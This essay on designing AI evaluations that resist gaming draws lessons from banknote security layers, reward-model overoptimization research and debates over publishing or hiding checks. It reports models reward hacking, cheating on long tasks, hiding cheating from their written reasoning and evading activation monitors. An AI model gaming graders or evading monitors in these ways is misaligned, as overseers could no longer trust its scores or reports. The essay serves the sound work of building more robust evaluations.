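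The risk in training depends on how often a model finds an exploit, not on money or fear of punishment, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that some attempt has produced. If a model solves a task honestly in 1 attempt out of 100 and finds an exploit in 1 out of 10, training rewards the exploit ten times as often. Hard tasks are the most vulnerable because honest successes on them are rare. This may partly explain why METR found so much cheating among apparent successes on its longest tasks.

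### When the output is its own proof

For some tasks, the easiest way to produce a convincing answer is to do the work. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, so sounding persuasive doesn't help. Similarly, when a model proves a new theorem in the language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step. The problem has to be new, or the model could copy a known solution.

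*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement. If someone translated the original problem into Lean badly, a valid proof may establish a different result, perhaps a much easier one. Flaws in the surrounding software can also make a proof look accepted when the kernel never checked it. The kernel itself can have bugs too. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, recounts how Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers.

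Evaluators can close most of these gaps with little effort. *ProofVMM* (2026) cites a list of checks for important proofs: the statement matches a trusted version, the code compiles cleanly, the theorem proved is the intended one, and an independent kernel accepts it. So far, models don't seem to exploit the translation step much. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found no systematic exploitation on 303 logic problems, though it warns that current methods would miss some kinds of exploitation.

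A correct answer to a fresh problem is good evidence that the model could solve that problem, provided nobody helped it. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence of inability, because a model can fail on purpose. Propensities can't be proven this way, because one honest answer doesn't establish a habit of honesty.

### How a proxy fails under pressure

Most evaluations have to rely on a proxy, a measure that usually goes along with quality but is not the same thing, such as a marking scheme that another model applies to essays. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this goes wrong. A model has three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49 percent each and true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2 percent and true quality of only 0.4, but it has a feature that the proxy overrates. The proxy scores are 0.62,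 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest.

In ordinary use this proxy looks fine, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly. Now let a developer generate n outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The averages become:

| Outputs generated (n) | Chance of keeping the bad output | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
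| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little selection by proxy score helps, because it mostly picks the better of the two common outputs, but heavy selection picks the rare output that the proxy scores too high. The proxy score keeps rising as selection increases, so it doesn't show when the results start getting worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models using reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model's score as the "true" score. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimized a language model's answers to score well on the proxies, and tracked how the true score changed.

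Their measure of optimization, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. For keeping the best of n answers, the gain in true score was

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. In the second, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimization before the true score fell. The models were small and from the GPT-3 generation, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might fail once models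 could manipulate a proxy deliberately.

Later papers found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the curve with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judging model checks answers against. They trained a model on medical questions with a cheap judge and regularly had a stronger judge, costing 20 times as much, grade the same answers. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

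The stronger judge is also a model and could be too harsh. But a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, so it could not explain why that curve fell while the other curve rose.

The early improvement isn't guaranteed either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows with a worked example that true quality can fall from the start if the proxy overrates an output that is already common. When *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The model had learned to add citations and legal jargon.

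Collecting more data to improve the proxy helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no more real benefit and may do harm. Doubling the gain requires four times the logarithm, so, ignoring constants, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Retraining the proxy along the way has limits too. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates repaired a proxy that gave only numerical scores, but training over-optimized it again within 200 steps each time.

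The practical answer for an evaluator is to do as Yang and colleagues did and keep a second, more resource-intensive measure out of the optimization, applying it at intervals. When the optimized score rises but the second score doesn't, the extra points are probably worthless.

### Gaming and improvement

Not every response to a test is a fake. *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early formal model of the problem, defined gaming as using methods that break no rules to gain an unintended advantage. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separated this from improvement. Let Y be the quality the evaluator cares about. The improvement that a test produces is

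I = (average Y after people respond to the test) − (average Y before).

If I is positive, the test encourages improvement. If people change their scores and Y does not rise, it encourages gaming.

Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers just happen to contribute more, applicants can add contributions without gaining any skill. The company can't tell which is true from the correlation alone. The researchers proved that designing a test that rewards improvement is in general as hard as working out what causes what. Even a measure that has no effect on ability can encourage improvement, though, if the easiest way to raise it is to become better.

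Training an AI model on new programming problems improves its ability as well as its score, while memorizing a benchmark's answers raises only the score. When a score rises, an evaluator can check whether the ability improved too by testing it in a different way.

### What the test leaves out

A developer can also improve a model honestly and still end up with a misleading score. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a developer who has never seen a test question but knows which kinds of task the test covers. They prove that if a published, fixed test leaves out some of the tasks that matter, there are always circumstances in which the developer's best choice is not the best model for society.

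Suppose that users need three skills equally, performance in each is the square root of the hours spent training it, and the developer has 100 hours. Splitting the hours evenly gives a total of 17.3. If the test covers only two of the skills, the developer gets the highest score by spending 50 hours on each of those and none on the third. The score on the tested skills then rises from 11.5 to 14.1, but the total for all three falls from 17.3 to 14.1.

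The model really is better at the tested skills, so its score is a fake only when someone reads it as evidence of general ability. An evaluator should therefore state which skills a test covers and avoid naming the test after something broader.

Truong and colleagues propose scoring models on tasks drawn at random from a private set. The best strategy for developers is then to train for everything they think the set might contain. This broadens their training only if they expect the set to be broad, and each round teaches them more about the set, so the evaluator has to keep finding and adding missing tasks. This is slow work. HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added about 20 benchmarks in five years.

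Models that use tools are harder to test thoroughly. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the evaluator must consider each pair of tools as well as each tool alone. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 things to test and 20 tools give 210. An evaluator who runs 50 of the 55 tests, then doubles that to 100 when the tools double, covers less than half of the 210. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it counts every interaction equally and a good evaluator would test the important ones first. Both theoretical models also assume that skills compete for a fixed budget, so the harm is smaller where training one skill improves others.

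### Combining measures so that ability pays

An evaluator can also favour honest work by scoring several tasks that use the same skills. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a student with a test and some homework. Suppose an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of study adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating. If both count equally, an hour of study earns 4 points in total, compared with 3 for either kind of cheating, even though study raises each mark more slowly.

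If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, the student could replace three hours of study with one hour of cheating and one of copying, get the same marks and have an hour left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no grading rule that rewards higher marks can then make the student study. In cases where such a rule can, a weighted sum of the marks is enough.

An AI evaluator should combine measures that all improve with real ability but that a model would have to fake in different ways. A coding test might combine results on hidden tests, a reviewer's judgement of the code and performance on a new project. The measures must not share a weakness, such as a grader that the model can tamper with, because one exploit would then raise every score.

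## Layering checks for the public, for professionals and for the issuer

Central banks also combine several measures, but they don't expect any one person to apply them all. A shopper, a cashier with a lamp and a central bank's sorting machine each check different features. These checks are the first three levels of a grading that the European Central Bank (ECB) created, which appears in Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features*. Level 4 is forensic examination, for use by police and central banks.

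### Features at each level

Most public features work because a copier or scanner records only a flat picture. Anderson and Williams explain that in raised (intaglio) printing, an engraver cuts the design into a plate, and a press forces the paper against thick ink in the grooves. This leaves ridges that a fingertip can feel and that flat printing can't produce. Papermakers create a watermark by varying the density of the fibres, so it appears when someone holds the note up to the light. A security thread, a thin strip inside the paper, appears then too. The National Research Council points out that both are hard to copy because most copying equipment works with reflected light. Colour-shifting ink changes colour when someone tilts the note, but a scan records the colour at only one angle.

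Security features for professionals depend on properties that the eye can't see. Under an ultraviolet lamp, genuine banknote paper stays dull while certain fibres and inks glow. An infrared viewer makes part of the design disappear, because inks that look alike in daylight can absorb infrared differently. Vending machines often use infrared or magnetic sensors, and a fake printed in ordinary ink lacks the magnetic pattern.

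Issuer-only features are usually rare compounds that only sensors in sorting machines can identify. De Heij reports a plan for the second series of euro notes that included four to six features for central banks' sorting machines, with two or three in the paper and two or three added in printing. A counterfeiter who obtained the right paper would still lack the right ink. The Atlanta Fed (2025) describes a sorting machine that can process 100,000 notes an hour.

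| Level | Who checks | Time per note | Typical features | Fakes it mainly stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, public | Anyone | 2 to 6 seconds | Raised print, watermark, thread, colour-shifting ink | Copies from home and office printers |
| 2, professional | Cashiers with a device, vending machines, commercial cash centres | Under 2 seconds in a shop, ideally | Ultraviolet, infrared and magnetic features | Convincing prints on the wrong paper or in the wrong ink |
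| 3, issuer-only | Central banks' sorting machines | About 0.04 seconds | Secret compounds | The best professional and state-sponsored fakes |

Where fakes get caught depends on their quality. According to the National Academies, people detect the vast majority of opportunists' fake dollars at or near the point of sale, and few of these fakes reach a Federal Reserve Bank. Some better fakes do. The Boston Fed's *Fed's counterfeiting experts fight flow of fake money* (2019) reports that the bank finds 20 to 25 counterfeits a day. An article from Keesing Technologies says that private operators' sorting centres and cash-recycling machines detect over 95 percent of the forged euro notes found. That figure probably understates cashiers' share of detections, since a cashier who hands back a suspicious note leaves no record.

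Features also move from the inner levels to the outer ones over time, and counterfeiters then imitate them. Central banks introduced ultraviolet features in the 1970s for their own machines, and Dutch shops began using them around 1985, encouraged by the Dutch central bank. By 2006, counterfeiters were trying to imitate the ultraviolet print on about 80 percent of fake euros. Suitable inks for ink-jet printers had become easy to buy, and many fakes glowed more brightly than genuine notes, which made them more convincing to cashiers. The central bank then told shops to stop relying on ultraviolet lamps. AI evaluators face the same problem when a model learns to produce answers that a grader scores higher than good ones.

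### What people actually check

In a 2009 survey that de Heij cites, 40 percent of Dutch retailers used no device to check notes, 33 percent used an ultraviolet lamp and 22 percent used an automatic detector. Almost nobody used a magnifying glass, although euro notes then carried at least seven kinds of microscopic text meant for retailers to read with one.

The public checks even less. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* (Van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2020) cites a Dutch survey in which 70 percent of respondents said they had not deliberately checked a single note in five years. Dutch people could recall about 2.5 security features on average, and few could recall four. Mitchell's *Banknote Security* reports that 75 percent knew that euro notes have a watermark but only 5 percent knew what it depicts. Someone who doesn't know the picture is unlikely to notice a wrong one. In 2020 the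 German central bank reported a marked increase in fakes whose makers hadn't tried to mimic the security features, so some counterfeiters apparently expect people not to check.

People are much better at spotting counterfeits when someone asks them to look. For *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?*, van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues (2016) gave 250 consumers and 261 cashiers in the Netherlands and Germany 200 notes each, including 20 fakes that had circulated. Without any devices, consumers caught 79 percent of the fakes, taking about six seconds per note, and cashiers caught 88 percent. In an earlier Dutch experiment, described in *Counterfeit or genuine* (Jonker, Scholten and colleagues, 2006), cash handlers without aids identified 98 percent of fakes, and practice soon brought untrained consumers up to the level of experienced handlers.

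People probably detect fewer fakes in everyday life than these rates suggest. Participants in the 2016 experiment knew that every stack contained at least one fake, and one note in ten was fake, compared with about one in 33,000 in circulation. People miss targets more often when they are rare. In a visual search experiment that van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes describe, observers were over four times as likely to miss a target when targets appeared in 1 percent of trials as when they appeared in half.

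When fakes are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber the fakes caught. Cashiers in the 2016 experiment rejected 4.8 percent of genuine notes, and consumers rejected 8.3 percent. If cashiers were equally suspicious at work, among a million notes containing 30 fakes they would catch about 26 fakes and reject about 48,000 genuine notes. No shop would tolerate rejecting around 1,800 genuine notes for each fake caught. An evaluator who screens thousands of test runs for a rare kind of cheating has the same problem, and needs either a very low false-alarm rate or an easy way to recheck each alarm.

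The 2020 study also compared sight with touch. It measured performance with

d′ = z(share of fakes caught) − z(share of genuine notes rejected),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives 0, and the researchers took 1.25 as reasonably good. Members of the public who saw a picture of a note for half a second scored about 0.86, although most of them felt they were guessing. Looking for longer did not reliably help. When they could see and feel a real note, they scored about 1.8 after roughly a second and 2.4 when they had up to ten seconds. The groups handling real notes were small, with 15 members of the public in each. Still, the results suggest that touch gives people information they can't get by looking for longer.

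### Do more features mean fewer fakes?

If most people check two or three features, adding a thirtieth may achieve little. Central Banking's *Watermarks and intaglio printing remain top security features*, which reports a 2020 survey of central banks, says more features do not necessarily reduce counterfeiting. Over 90 percent of respondents still used watermarks and intaglio, two of the oldest features.

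A long list of security features does not guarantee fewer fakes. From 1989 the Dutch central bank capped its guilder notes at 20 features, while the first euro notes had between 26 and 37, depending on who counted. Yet the Netherlands registered 16,299 fake guilder notes in 2000 and 54,949 fake euros in 2009. This is not a fair test of the features, because a currency used across a continent attracts more counterfeiters and the euro figure includes fakes from abroad.

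Too few features can also be a problem. De Heij attributes the wave of fake Canadian $10 notes partly to the design's insufficient security. Counterfeits of the $10 peaked at 1,292 ppm in 2004. The Bank of Canada reissued its $5 and $10 notes with more features, including a shiny holographic stripe that anyone can see. The counterfeiting rate for all Canadian notes fell from 470 ppm in 2004 to below 50 ppm in 2010, though other measures may have contributed.

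The number of features people check seems to matter more than the number of features the note has. In the 2016 experiment, participants who reported checking more features caught more fakes. Careful people may both check more features and catch more fakes, so this doesn't prove that checking an extra feature would help a careless person. But it fits the Bank of Canada's advice that shops check two or three features, and its warning that detection machines often verify only one.

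Extra features also add less protection if one tool reads them all. The first euro notes had 11 ultraviolet features, and a cashier checked them with one lamp. Similarly, 500 extra benchmark questions add less protection if they all depend on one grader.

### When only the issuer's check held

The superdollar is the best-known case of a counterfeit that got past the checks for the public and for professionals. Michael Merritt, a US Secret Service official, told the Senate that it often went undetected until it reached a Federal Reserve Bank (*Statement of Michael Merritt*, 2006). Its makers used the same intaglio method as the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, on paper of similar composition with coloured fibres, a thread and a watermark, so it had nearly every feature that a member of the public might look for.

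The Federal Reserve's equipment was better at detecting superdollars. *Swiss authorities question U.S. counterfeiting charges against North Korea* (Hall, 2007) quotes a Swiss police report saying that the issuing bank can easily recognise the notes by their altered infrared properties. According to the report, the superdollar had therefore caused the United States hardly any economic damage.

The outer layers still offered some protection. Route Fifty's *Secret Service stays on the trail of funny money* (2006) recounts that a cash handler in the Philippines caught the first known superdollar in December 1989 by the feel of the paper. Merritt said that some commercial machines could detect the notes, and so could people with minimal training. But many people who received the notes had neither the training nor a machine.

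The issuer's check also did little for people far from the issuer. In Taiwan in 2004 and Peru in 2005, many banks and merchants refused all $100 notes after small caches of superdollars were discovered. A shopkeeper in Lima could not tell the notes apart as the Federal Reserve could, so refusing every $100 note was the safe choice.

The US government found that North Korea produced the superdollar, which North Korea denies. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency* treats North Korea's passing of such notes as confirmed, but reports considerable doubt that the country could make them. The Swiss police also doubted that it could, because its presses dated from the 1970s and its own currency was of poor quality.

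Accounts of how the notes were made also differ. Merritt described the notes' paper as reverse-engineered. Hall (2008), in *U.S. counterfeiting charges against N. Korea based on shaky evidence*, reports that Thomas Ferguson, a former director of the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, thought the makers had access to some government's printing equipment. Klaus Bender, who wrote a book on banknote printing, called the counterfeit an illegal parallel print of a genuine note.

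Whoever made the notes learned from the checks. Merritt said that new versions corrected flaws that banks and police had used to detect earlier ones, and the Swiss police knew of 19 versions. This case can't fully prove that the innermost check held, because the $50 million in seizures up to 2006 includes only notes that somebody recognised. A version that also passed the Federal Reserve's machines would not appear in the figures. Similarly, an AI evaluator who has never caught a model defeating a secret test can't conclude that no model has done so.

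### Three layers for an AI evaluation

The public layer of an AI evaluation consists of results that users can reproduce. The developer publishes the tasks, grading program and settings so that a sceptical customer can rerun a sample. Rerunning the sample catches invented scores and lucky runs that the developer selected, but not contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will score just as well for the customer. A customer can get around this by writing ten new tasks based on their own work. When the output can be verified directly, as with a proof in Lean, checking it can be nearly as quick as holding a banknote up to the light. Most customers will never rerun anything, just as most people never check a banknote, so this layer has to be quick and easy to use.

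In the professional layer, outside evaluators such as METR, AISI and CAISI use special access to test the model. They may get a version without its usual safeguards, permission to run many more trials, or the model's written reasoning. With the full records of a run, they can see whether the model repaired a program itself or looked up the repair. This layer's main weakness is that it relies on what the model writes and does. AISI found that when a model cheats, its reasoning often does not mention the cheating.

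The issuer-only layer has two parts. One is a private test that the model's developers cannot see. It protects against contamination and tuning to the test as long as it stays private. The other is a check on the model's internal activity.

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The simplest check on them is a probe. An evaluator records activations while the model does things whose nature is already known, such as giving honest and dishonest answers. A program then finds weights w and a threshold b such that

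w · h > b

for most of the dishonest answers and few of the honest ones, where h is the list of activations and w · h is their weighted sum. The evaluator can then apply the same rule to new answers. A more ambitious method translates activations into ordinary text that a person or another model can read.

Evidence from a model's activations is useful because it does not depend on what the model writes. An answer might show no sign of cheating while the activations resemble those of known cheating, much as the superdollar looked right but had the wrong infrared properties.

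Checking a model's activations for honesty differs from checking a banknote for a secret compound in two ways. First, a central bank puts the compound into the note and knows what a genuine reading looks like, whereas nobody puts a marker for honesty into a model, so the evaluator has to infer one from examples, many of them staged, and may have to start again with the next model. Second, outsiders need the developer's help to see the activations unless it has published the model's weights (the numbers that define it). In practice, the developer may be the only one able to run this check, and it has an interest in the result.

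Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, says that tools that translate activations into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). It has had more success with translating activations into text, and Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on such tools.

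Central banks can use the innermost check to settle doubtful cases, but AI evaluators can't do this yet. They should treat an alarm from a monitor of the model's internal activity as a reason to investigate, but give little weight to the absence of one. They should also find out whether the developer trained the model against the monitor, since such training can teach the model to evade it.

### When layers fail together

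Layering checks is attractive because their small failure rates multiply. The Dutch central bank reasoned that a counterfeiter of its guilder notes might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reproducing any one feature well. The chance of reproducing three statistically independent features would then be 1 in a billion, which the bank considered safe.

The word "independent" carries most of that argument. Suppose three layers of an AI evaluation miss 30, 20 and 10 percent of fakes. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

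0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

Now suppose that one shared weakness defeats all three layers in 5 percent of cases, and that they fail independently in the rest. The share becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 = 0.0557, or about 5.6 percent.

That is more than nine times as many. In general, if the shared weakness applies in a fraction c of cases and the layers miss fractions m₁, m₂ and m₃ of the remaining cases, the total share missed is c + (1 − c)m₁m₂m₃. This share cannot fall below c, however good the individual layers become. The table shows how this affects an evaluator's choice of what to improve.

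| Set-up | Fakes missed |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.6% |
| The same layers with a shared weakness in 5% of cases | 5.6% |
| As above, with the best layer missing 5% instead of 10% | 5.3% |
| As above, with a fourth layer instead, which misses 10% and shares the weakness | 5.1% |
| As above, with a fourth layer that misses 50% but does not share the weakness | 2.8% |

When checks are layered, one that misses half of all fakes helps far more than a better one that misses the same fakes as the other checks.

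The share of fakes that use the shared weakness is also likely to rise above 5 percent. In this example, nine in ten of the fakes that get through use it. Counterfeiters copy what works, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, so both tend to move towards that weakness. If half of all fakes used it, the three layers together would miss just over 50 percent of fakes.

A banknote experiment provides some evidence on whether layered checks fail independently. The 2020 study by van der Horst and colleagues summarises this Canadian experiment, in which participants detected 87 percent of fakes by sight alone and 74 percent by touch alone. If the senses failed independently and people rejected every note that seemed wrong to either one, they would miss 13 percent of 26 percent, or about 3.4 percent. Participants using both senses missed 8 percent. Some fakes may both look and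 feel genuine, but people may also ignore an odd feel when a note looks right. Evaluators can avoid the second problem by recording each layer's verdict before anyone sees the others.

### Choosing layers that fail for different reasons

An evaluator choosing layers should begin by asking what single fact about a model or a test could defeat several of them at once. Some common answers are these:

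| Shared weakness | Layers it can defeat together | A check that doesn't share it |
|---|---|---|
| The answers have leaked | The published score and a customer's rerun of the same test | New tasks written after the model's training ended |
| The same model does all the judging | Marking of answers and automated review of transcripts | A program that tests the result, or an expert who reads a sample |
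| The model can alter the test environment | Every score and log produced there | A copy of the work, tested on a separate machine |
| The model recognises the test | Public, professional and private tests that all look like tests | Records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use |
| The developer controls all access | Outside tests and checks on internal activity that use a version the developer supplies | Tests on the released product, bought anonymously |

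The evaluator can then check whether the layers fail independently by testing them on the fakes that attackers produced before the test was issued. Suppose one layer misses 30 percent of 200 known fakes and another misses 20 percent. If they fail independently, about 12 fakes should get past both. If 35 do, the layers probably share a weakness, and the evaluator can examine those 35 fakes to find it.

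Ruling out a small weakness shared by all the layers takes a fairly large collection of known fakes. If none of n fakes gets past every layer, the evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate at which such fakes get through is below 3/n. That limit is 5 percent for 60 fakes and 1 percent for 300. It holds only for fakes like those tested, so the collection should include several kinds of attack rather than 300 variations on one.

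Extra layers also bring more false alarms. If three independent layers each wrongly reject 5 percent of honest results, and a single rejection fails a model, about 14 percent of honest results will fail. A cashier who doubts a note can try another feature or ask for a different note before accusing anyone. An evaluator can similarly check each alarm with a layer that works differently. For example, if a monitor of internal activity raises an alarm, a person can read the transcript and rerun the task on a clean machine. The evaluator should decide in advance what happens if the layers still disagree. For a dangerous capability, that might mean delaying the release until someone can explain the alarm, while for a routine product comparison, publishing both results may be enough.

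## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

A shopkeeper can only look for a security feature that somebody has described, and counterfeiters can study the same description. A secret feature stays useful for longer, but everyone except the issuer has to take it on trust. Central banks choose between publishing and secrecy for every feature on a note, and AI evaluators have to make the same choice for every part of a test.

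### What publication costs and what it buys

A made-up example shows why central banks publish some security features. Suppose people use a published check in 30 percent of handovers, and it catches 80 percent of the fakes they examine. It then stops 24 percent of fakes at each handover. A secret check catches 99 percent of the fakes it examines, but a note reaches the central bank's machines only once in 50 handovers, so the secret check stops about 2 percent per handover. The published check stops more fakes until counterfeiters imitate the feature so well that people catch fewer than about 7 percent of the fakes they examine.

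Publishing how a security feature works does little harm if counterfeiters lack the equipment to copy it. Murdoch and Laurie (2004) point out in *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* that intaglio and watermarking techniques are well known and still quite secure. A counterfeiter who understands intaglio still needs a press. Disclosure is riskier for machine-read features, because a counterfeiter who learns what a sensor measures may only need to buy the right ink. Issuers therefore guard the details of these features. In 2021 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing asked suppliers for machine-readable features that are "hard to identify even by subject matter experts", as Mitchell reports in *New Features Sought for US Currency*.

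Test questions are more like the machine-read features, because a model that has the answers needs nothing else to score well. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early example in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, where OpenAI's GPT-4 solved all 10 older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of 10 recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard, the chance that all ten successes would fall among the older problems would be about 1 in 185,000.

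But publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. OpenAI published GraphWalks, a test of whether a model can follow links through a very long list, together with its answers and scoring method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the errors Anthropic found when it used the test. The suggested scoring gave a model zero for correctly returning an empty list. In 24 cases, the official answer included an item that the instructions told the model to leave out. One type of question was also worded ambiguously, and models interpreted it in different ways. If OpenAI had kept the test private, these errors could have distorted scores for years without anyone outside the company noticing.

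### The pattern that makes copiers refuse

The best-known secret on modern banknotes is a pattern that makes copiers stop. According to *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006), designers had long drawn notes with fine lines that produce visible distortions in a low-resolution copy. High-resolution copiers could reproduce those lines without the distortions, so central banks added the pattern.

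In about 1996, banknotes began to carry a pattern that helps photocopiers recognise them, without any public announcement. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found it in early 2002 while experimenting with a colour photocopier that refused to copy banknotes. He named it after the constellation Orion and the currency code EUR. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) describes five circles, each a millimetre across and usually yellow, green or orange. They stand out in the blue channel of a scanned image, where a simple program can find them and check their arrangement. Some designers hid the pattern in the artwork. On a former English £20 note the circles are the heads of musical notes, and on the US $20 they are the zeros in tiny yellow 20s.

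Central banks also asked software companies to block banknote images, which became public in January 2004 when Photoshop users found that Adobe's program wouldn't open them. In an internal email, *Cat's out of the bag*, Foster (2004) told colleagues at the US Federal Reserve that events were "unfolding much as we anticipated". The banks had given Adobe a communication kit in advance, and they planned to confirm on their website that the blocking system was in use. The Federal Reserve also said publicly that a group of central banks had developed it, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). The banks admitted that the system existed but never documented how it worked.

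Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, used a program to generate test images and recorded which ones the currency-detection software refused. The photocopier he tested relied only on the five circles printed on banknotes, but the software still refused images after he blanked out the circles, so it used some other method. He learned this without seeing the code, because anyone could give the software an image and see whether it was refused. An AI evaluator who returns a score to everyone who asks reveals information in the same way.

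Both defences stayed in use after they were discovered. The circles appear on the second series of euro notes, which began in 2013, on Swiss notes from 2016 and on the Japanese notes of 2024. The software has lasted too. Digimarc, which built the detection system, earned 41 percent of its 2025 revenue from its contract with the central banks, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The contract runs until the end of 2029.

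It makes sense that the defences would still work after people discovered them, because they are aimed at opportunists who put a note on an office copier, and knowing about the circles doesn't remove them from the note. Murdoch and Laurie thought that even a way around the software might not matter if the aim was only to stop casual counterfeiting. But long use doesn't prove that the defences work, and nobody publishes a count of the fakes they prevent.

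The secrecy caused problems for honest users. Adobe never saw the source code or the details of the method, and it had rejected earlier versions because they blocked too many innocent images. Adobe's product manager conceded that the version it accepted still blocked some lawful uses. Programs whose licences require public source code could not include the system.

An evaluator can apply the central banks' approach to software that monitors a test for cheating by announcing that the software exists, keeping its details private, and assuming that those details will become known. If a monitor would become useless once a developer learned how it works, the evaluator should not rely on it much even while its details are secret.

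### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued in 1883 that a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Computer security still follows this rule. Designs leak because many people have to know them and they take years to replace, whereas a key takes only a moment to change. Publishing the design also lets friendly experts look for its flaws.

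Murdoch and Laurie note that people in computer security generally disapprove of relying on a secret design, although keeping some details hidden can help. They found that opinions in document security were mixed.

In an AI evaluation, the questions and answers in current use are the closest equivalent to a key. To apply Kerckhoffs's rule, an evaluator can imagine a developer who has the grading program, the settings and a full list of the skills tested, and lacks only the questions, then ask whether a high score from that developer would still mean anything. For many benchmarks it would not. The attacks by Wang and colleagues mostly exploited shared environments and easily fooled graders, so keeping the questions secret would not have stopped them. Hiding the grader might delay such an attack, but fixing the grader is safer.

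The comparison with a key has limits. A cryptographic key is a random number that takes no effort to replace and is no less secure after its owner uses it. Good test questions may need weeks of expert work, and every use exposes them to the model under test. The test's design also gives hints about the questions. A developer who knows that a test consists of contest geometry can train on thousands of similar problems, which may teach the model geometry or only the patterns common to such problems. Some benchmarks get closer to a true key by generating new questions from templates for every run, but a model can then raise its score by learning the templates.

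Physicists have designed, in theory, a banknote that anyone can verify and nobody can copy. It would store a quantum state, which the laws of physics prevent anyone from duplicating. In the earliest designs, only the bank could check the note, because checking required the bank's secret. In 2012, Scott Aaronson and Paul Christiano proposed a version that anyone could check. The bank hides a mathematical object called a subspace in the note's quantum state and publishes a procedure that recognises it. The procedure leaves a genuine note intact and gives a forger no practical way to make a second one. Cryptographers later broke the specific formulas they suggested for this procedure, but the general idea survived in other constructions. Nobody can yet store such a state in a note that people could carry.

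Test questions are ordinary data, which anyone can copy perfectly. AI evaluation comes closest to this ideal with tasks whose answer is its own proof, such as proving a new theorem in Lean.

### When uncertainty discourages gaming

Braverman and Garg (2020), whose results Truong and colleagues summarise, studied whether a test should be unpredictable when people can pay to change their features in order to pass. They measured a test's efficiency as its accuracy minus the money people waste on such changes, and proved that the most efficient test must include some randomness.

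Suppose passing is worth $10 million to a developer and each faked point costs $1 million. If the pass mark is 70, any developer with an honest score between 60 and 70 gains by faking the missing points. If the chance of passing instead rises evenly from zero at 60 points to 100 percent at 80, each extra point adds 5 percentage points to the chance. That is worth $500,000, less than the point costs to fake, so no developer gains by faking. The drawback is that a model with 65 points passes one time in four, and a model with 75 points fails one time in four.

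The result depends on two conditions that AI evaluators may not be able to meet:

- The evaluator has to stick to the lottery, even when it has a score of 75 in front of it and would rather pass the model.
- Each developer gets one attempt. With ten, the model with 65 points would pass at least once in 94 percent of cases.

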